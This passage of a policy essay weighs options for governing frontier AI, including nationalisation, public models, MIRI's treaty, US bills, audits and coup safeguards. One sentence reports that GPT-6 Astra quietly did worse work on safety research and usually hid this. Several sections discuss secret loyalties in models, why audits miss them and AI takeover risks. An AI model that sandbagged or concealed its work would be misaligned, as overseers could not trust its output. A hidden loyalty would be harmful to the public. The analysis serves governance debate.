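| Golden share limited to releases | None needed | A veto over releases |
| Corporation tax | 21% | None |

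### Taking over whole companies

A golden share would let the government stop a release, but managers would still decide everything else. In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig of the Singaporean bank DBS and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the industry. They compared AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can supply electricity or destroy cities. They also feared that a few firms would turn their wealth into political power. They thought the public deserved a return on the research it had paid for and the data it had produced. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* sets out their argument and replies to it.

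The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs. He cites a draft law, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. He argues more convincingly that outsiders cannot see inside AI companies, so they have to guess whether a warning about extinction is sincere or a way to sell shares.

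A reply in The Business Times argues that people can fence off uranium but not software that has already spread to millions of laptops. This is true of existing models, but training the next frontier model takes enormous data centres, which a state could easily find and seize. The state's advantage would be temporary, though, because open-weight models would probably catch up within months. The reply also warns that nationalised AI would probably be slower and less capable. People who think companies are moving too fast to be safe might see that as a benefit.

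Price is a more practical obstacle. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic and OpenAI together were worth about $2.75 trillion in late 2026, nearly 14 times the $200 billion in research and development that Congress oversees. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose waiting until the companies fail, when they would be cheap. (Nathan Sanders is a researcher, not the senator.) The government would then turn the research teams into something like national laboratories and run the data centres like public utilities. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November makes such a failure look less likely than it did when they wrote in August.

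Schneier and Sanders would also cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let those who objected leave. A government can seize weights and data centres but cannot make people work for it. If the safety staff were among those who left, the government would have a powerful model and fewer people who understood it.

It is also doubtful that the state would be more careful. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed proposals to pace AI development, according to CoinGape, but Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Nationalising the two companies that month would have given them an owner openly less willing to slow down. A later president might think differently, but a nationalised industry would change direction with each election.

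Thierer opposes even small public stakes. He expects officials to pick winners, companies to spend their energy pleasing politicians, and America to lose the competition and private investment that gave it its lead. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later helped dismantle the board that set American airlines' routes and fares, because he thought the airlines had captured it. The same could happen to officials responsible for a state AI project, who might overlook its faults because they would share the blame.

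Thierer also worries about free speech, since a government that can direct AI companies can influence what their models tell people. This risk is serious, and Chinese regulation already seems to have this effect on Chinese models, even though the government doesn't own most of them. One of Thierer's examples is the head of the US broadcasting regulator, who threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the war in Iran and could do so without owning shares in a broadcaster. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, but his example suggests that regulators can misuse their powers in much the same way as owners.

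### One project or several

A government that took over several developers could keep them separate or merge them. Merging them would end the race between American companies and leave fewer places for an accident to start. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did would be 23%, so a single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 23%. It would also have only one set of weights to guard, though foreign spies would know where to look.

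Merging American AI companies into one national project would not end the race with China. Pooling their researchers and chips might give the project a longer lead, which it could use to work on safety. But China would probably see the project as a military programme and try harder to catch up.

A merger would also make a coup easier, so Forethought advises against centralising unless other risks require it. With several projects, one company's experts can search another's model for a secret loyalty, and an employee who resigns in protest can find similar work elsewhere. If a merged project were secret, few people outside it would know what its leaders were doing with the best AI.

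The case for merging therefore depends heavily on whether the merged project would use its lead to be careful. If it raced against China at full speed, the merger would concentrate power and add little safety. A merger is also hard to reverse. A government can merge separate projects later if the race between them gets worse, but it may struggle to break up a project whose leaders already control the world's most capable systems.

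An international project could also reduce racing between countries. If American and Chinese staff worked together, neither government could easily build a hidden loyalty into the AI without the other noticing. But each side would be teaching the other how to build frontier AI, and if they fell out, both could leave and start racing from a more advanced position. If the partnership lasted, there might be no strong outside project left to check it. Its members would therefore need power over one another, such as a rule that several governments must agree before anyone can use the most capable model.

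### Building public AI instead

A government could also leave the companies as they are and build its own model. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, told Mother Jones that owning part of the AI companies would leave people as "passengers on this ride". Cavello prefers public AI, meaning systems that anyone can use and adapt, that are accountable to the public, and that are maintained like other public infrastructure. One way to support it would be to reserve 20% of data centre capacity for public purposes. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* compares a public model to a public option in health insurance, because private companies would have to match its price, quality and ethical standards to compete.

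Public AI mainly addresses dependence on a few suppliers. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) points out that an American company's data centres would still be subject to American law if they were moved to Canada. Three months later, the US government's order against Fable showed how much that can matter. A Canadian public model could have replaced Fable only if it was nearly as capable, but schools and hospitals that used the public model would have kept working.

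Such projects can fail to deliver even that independence. Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in British start-ups. According to New Statesman's *Who owns the future?* (2026), more than one in three of the companies it backed are American-owned, and the government attached no conditions to its investments. The government therefore cannot stop these companies from moving abroad or selling to a large technology firm. The fund is worth less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The fund could pay for adapting good open-weight models to British needs, but it would not keep a developer at the frontier for long.

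A public model that stays behind the frontier adds little to the risk of catastrophe, because people can already download something as capable. A public developer that reached the frontier would add another competitor to the race. It could improve matters if it were unusually careful, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in their model, but its two main promises, safety and openness, would then conflict. Citizens have a good claim to inspect and use a model they paid for, but if it were as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, publishing its weights would also give it to criminals. The developer could publish its training methods, spending and test results and keep the weights private. People would then depend on a public body for access much as they now depend on a company, although they could at least vote out the government that ran it.

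## Rules that bind every owner, and choices about what to build

Some policies could make AI less dangerous without relying on its owner to be trustworthy. The most drastic would ban both companies and governments from building AI far smarter than people. Milder ones would let development continue but hold every developer to the same rules.

### An international halt

If nobody can build superintelligence safely, as MIRI argues, giving it to a better owner will not help. MIRI's governance researchers have therefore drafted a treaty to stop everyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller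 ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another model that large. People could keep using the models they already had.

The coalition would check compliance mainly by watching computer chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

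A limit on computing power would not last on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would slip under the 10²⁴ limit after *t* years, where:

3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2

The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough that governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban might last for decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems.

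They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would pressure countries that refused to join, starting with export controls and sanctions. If a project still went ahead, coalition members could use other means to disrupt it, as countries have done against weapons programmes.

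No government is close to signing this. In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A purely American ban would achieve little if the six-month estimate is right. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes even a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. That is a good argument against the US stopping alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that also bound China, unless China could cheat.

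Time may be a bigger problem for the draft treaty than Amodei's objection. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a system that can do much of AI research by itself. Once such a system exists, they say, inspectors would need more invasive controls, covering what people run as well as what they train. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models already write their own internal code. A treaty signed in a few years would probably need much more surveillance than the one MIRI drafted in 2025.

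### Would enforcement concentrate power too?

The blog post *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) called an earlier MIRI paper on halting AI an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". The post objected to chip tracking, centralised data centres and remote off-switches built into hardware, because governments could abuse them.

The worry resembles Winner's worry about plutonium. A hospital group that wanted to run its own copy of Kimi K3 would need about 35 H100s, more than twice the limit. It would therefore have to use a monitored facility and lose some of the independence that made an open-weight model attractive.

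Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers but think the present course is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Those people would have far more power than an inspector who can stop a training run. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that whoever controlled such a system would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

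This is convincing for people who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away would expect the surveillance to begin at once and the benefit to come much later, if at all. The treaty's safeguards are also uneven. China and the United States would at first be the only members of its governing council, and each would have a strong reason to expose the other's cheating but little reason to object if the other used chip monitoring against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and openness about their use, but people would depend on their own courts to enforce those limits.

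### Three federal bills and three state laws

Most lawmakers want to regulate frontier AI rather than stop it. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump, AP reports. Senator Adam Schiff thinks voluntary promises cannot last, because companies that put safety first risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

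*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills: Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them.

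Tam's *United States* describes the state laws that developers already have to prepare for. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the deadlines for reporting accidents.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR | Senate bill | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE | House discussion draft | Government safety standards, liability | Government evaluators inside companies |
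| FRONTIER, revised | House proposal | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| California | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | No audit required |
| New York | Starts January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No audit required |
| Illinois | Starts January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

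The state laws mostly make companies write down their own safety rules and report when something goes wrong. This helps outsiders notice a company that breaks its promises, but a company could comply by promising very little. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI and several others asked that the government set the standards instead (ARI, 2026). SAFE would do that, and would also let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

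Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR would put into law roughly what the Trump administration already does informally. That could be an improvement even if officials made the same decisions, because a company that lost its models, as Anthropic did in June, could check the decision against a statute. SAFE's timing is a serious weakness, because the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

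### What a common standard does to a race

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can represent Schiff's argument about falling behind. In that model, with a lead of 0.2 and maximum hostility between the teams, the leader chose a safety level of only 0.2, which gave an 80% risk of disaster.

We can add to the original model a law that nobody may go below a safety level of 0.5. A rival at that minimum can beat the leader only if the leader's level is above 0.7. The leader can therefore raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%. A minimum of 0.8 would let the leader be completely safe. The leader takes more care than the law requires because its rivals can no longer get ahead by dropping below the minimum.

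If the law applied only to the leader, a foreign rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. The risk would be about 70%, slightly lower than with no law, but the leader would lose to a rival whose success it dreads. This helps explain why American companies and politicians who fear China resist rules that China does not share. The example also assumes that regulators can measure safety, which is doubtful when developers often cannot tell how dangerous a model is.

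### Audits, fines and liability

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to compensate Hugging Face for the 2026 attack. Liability works best for harms of about that size, which a company can afford to pay for.

An audit can expose a company to a penalty before any disaster happens. The firm in the earlier example had 40 to lose and chose 1 unit of care, although 9 would have been best for society. Taking 9 units would cost the firm 9.4, including its expected losses, while taking 1 would cost it 3. Suppose that an auditor checks the firm before release, and that a firm caught taking too little care loses everything. The firm would then do better to take 9 units if the auditor had more than about a 17% chance of catching it. An auditor could therefore miss careless firms quite often and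 still have a large effect, provided the penalty was severe.

Real penalties are much smaller. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would set fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or shut down a system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A rich developer in a close race might just pay a fine, so the power to block a release matters more than the penalty.

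The Kill Switch Act also shows how easily a definition can leave out the case lawmakers had in mind. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the developers choose and pay the auditors themselves, auditors who depend on them for work will have a reason to overlook problems. The arrangement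 will then need some protection, such as a regulator that assigns the auditors.

Owners also help write the rules. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. On 30 November Amodei published a tougher outline, which included risk assessments before training, evaluators with almost the same access as employees, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. He added that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams. Competitors may not delay training unless a law requires it.

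### Where these rules stop

Audits, incident reports, liability and release standards mostly address the incentives of an owner who wants to avoid a disaster but is tempted to cut corners. They do less about an owner who wants to misuse the system, because that person may never release it. Approval before release, as in MONITOR, would not stop a company's leaders from using an unreleased model to plan a seizure of power. SAFE would do more to prevent this, since its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally.

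The state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk also focus on sudden disasters. The deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A company could gradually become too powerful for anyone to check without causing such an incident.

None of the federal bills offers much protection against a president, because the commerce secretary answers to him. The president could have a rival's model blocked and leave a loyal company alone. Keeping state regulators helps because he cannot dismiss them. In November, a California agency proposed letting state officials halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, subject to court review, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state legislature would first have to agree.

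### Safeguards against the people in command

Forethought's report on coups recommends measures aimed at the leaders of AI companies and governments. The first is that developers publish rules on what their systems will do and for whom, including a rule against helping anyone seize power. Staff and outsiders can then recognise a secret exception as a violation. Without published rules, an executive who wanted a special version of a model could present it as an ordinary business decision.

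The second is to audit models for secret loyalties. Testing the finished model will often fail to find them. If a hidden loyalty affected the model's behaviour in only one situation in a million, 100,000 random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Auditors would have a better chance if they could also inspect the training data and the records of who changed the model. SAFE's evaluators would be well placed to do this because they work inside the company, but evaluators employed by the government would offer little protection against the head of that government.

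Forethought also wants developers to share access to their best systems with several independent bodies, so that a legislature or a court could use AI as good as the executive's. It advises armies to buy AI from several suppliers. How much this helps depends on what the other suppliers' systems would do in a coup. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its systems, and any such loyalties are to the same plotter.

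| Military AI supply | Chance that the plotter has enough loyal systems |
| --- | --- |
| One supplier | 5% |
| Three suppliers, and the plotter needs two | 0.7% |
| Three suppliers, and the plotter needs only one | 14% |

Davidson thought a tenth of the forces might be enough for a coup if the rest stood aside. In that case, adding suppliers would make a coup more likely, because any one of them could provide a tenth loyal to the plotters. Having several suppliers is safer only if the other systems, or enough human soldiers, would act against the plotters. Somebody would have to decide in advance when an AI system may intervene, and a mistake in that decision could be very dangerous.

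A model could also refuse to take part. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under it, Claude should never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether they are still subject to courts, elections or other checks, and whether they are acting openly.

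This is a real attempt to recreate the soldier who refuses an illegal order, but Anthropic can still retrain the model. The same constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it, with good reason, since a model with bad aims that resisted correction would be extremely dangerous. But the refusal then protects the public only while nobody at the company can quietly remove it. Rules that require several people to approve any change to the model, with a record that outsiders can inspect, would therefore protect the public as much as the refusal itself. The constitution also covers Anthropic's general models but not every specialised one, and a refusal would matter most in a specialised military model.

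A model trained to refuse may still fail to refuse at the right time or to disclose that it is refusing. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did worse work on legitimate safety research when it had ethical doubts, and usually didn't disclose this. A general who couldn't tell a lawful refusal from hidden sabotage would have good reason to reject the system.

Governments can also choose suppliers whose models refuse less. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September lets the Pentagon treat a supplier as a risk because the supplier trains its models to refuse some tasks. If Congress required every military AI system to refuse clearly illegal orders, a president could not avoid the safeguard by changing suppliers. He could still break the law, but he would need engineers willing to help him.

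### Whether to build it, and how

These safeguards assume that people will build very capable general systems and then try to control who uses them. Winner thought societies must choose whether to adopt a technology and, if they do, what form to give it. MIRI's treaty applies the first choice to superintelligence and the second to less capable AI. It would stop new, more capable general models but explicitly protect systems built for a particular purpose, such as self-driving cars.

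A narrow system makes some dangers much less likely. Whoever owns a program that only reads mammograms, and however badly its training went, it cannot take over a data centre. Developers could also restrict a general model to mammograms by limiting what customers may ask it, but a new owner could lift those restrictions far more easily than they could add abilities that a narrow system never learned.

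Companies have strong reasons to build general systems anyway. As Bourgon explained to Clearer Thinking, a model that learns to predict all kinds of text has to pick up broad abilities. A developer can sell such a model to a hospital, a bank and an army, whereas a system that only reads mammograms has one kind of customer. Choosing narrow AI would mean giving up some benefits, including those that depend on combining knowledge from different fields. How much to give up is partly a judgement about values, as with Winner's worker-run railway.

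People have largely lost the early freedom Winner described to shape today's chatbots, because companies and governments have built them into their work. They still have that freedom with superintelligence, since nobody depends on it yet. If MIRI is right that no owner could control it, deciding not to build it is the only choice that would make much difference. If MIRI is wrong, a permanent ban would give up enormous benefits, but a temporary one could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to find out whether an owner could control it.

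Choosing narrow systems would do much less to prevent misuse by their owners. A government can use face recognition to find protesters, and a narrow model that designs viruses could be as dangerous as a general one if misused. A society that gave up superintelligence would still have to decide who could own tools like these and who could stop the owners from misusing them.
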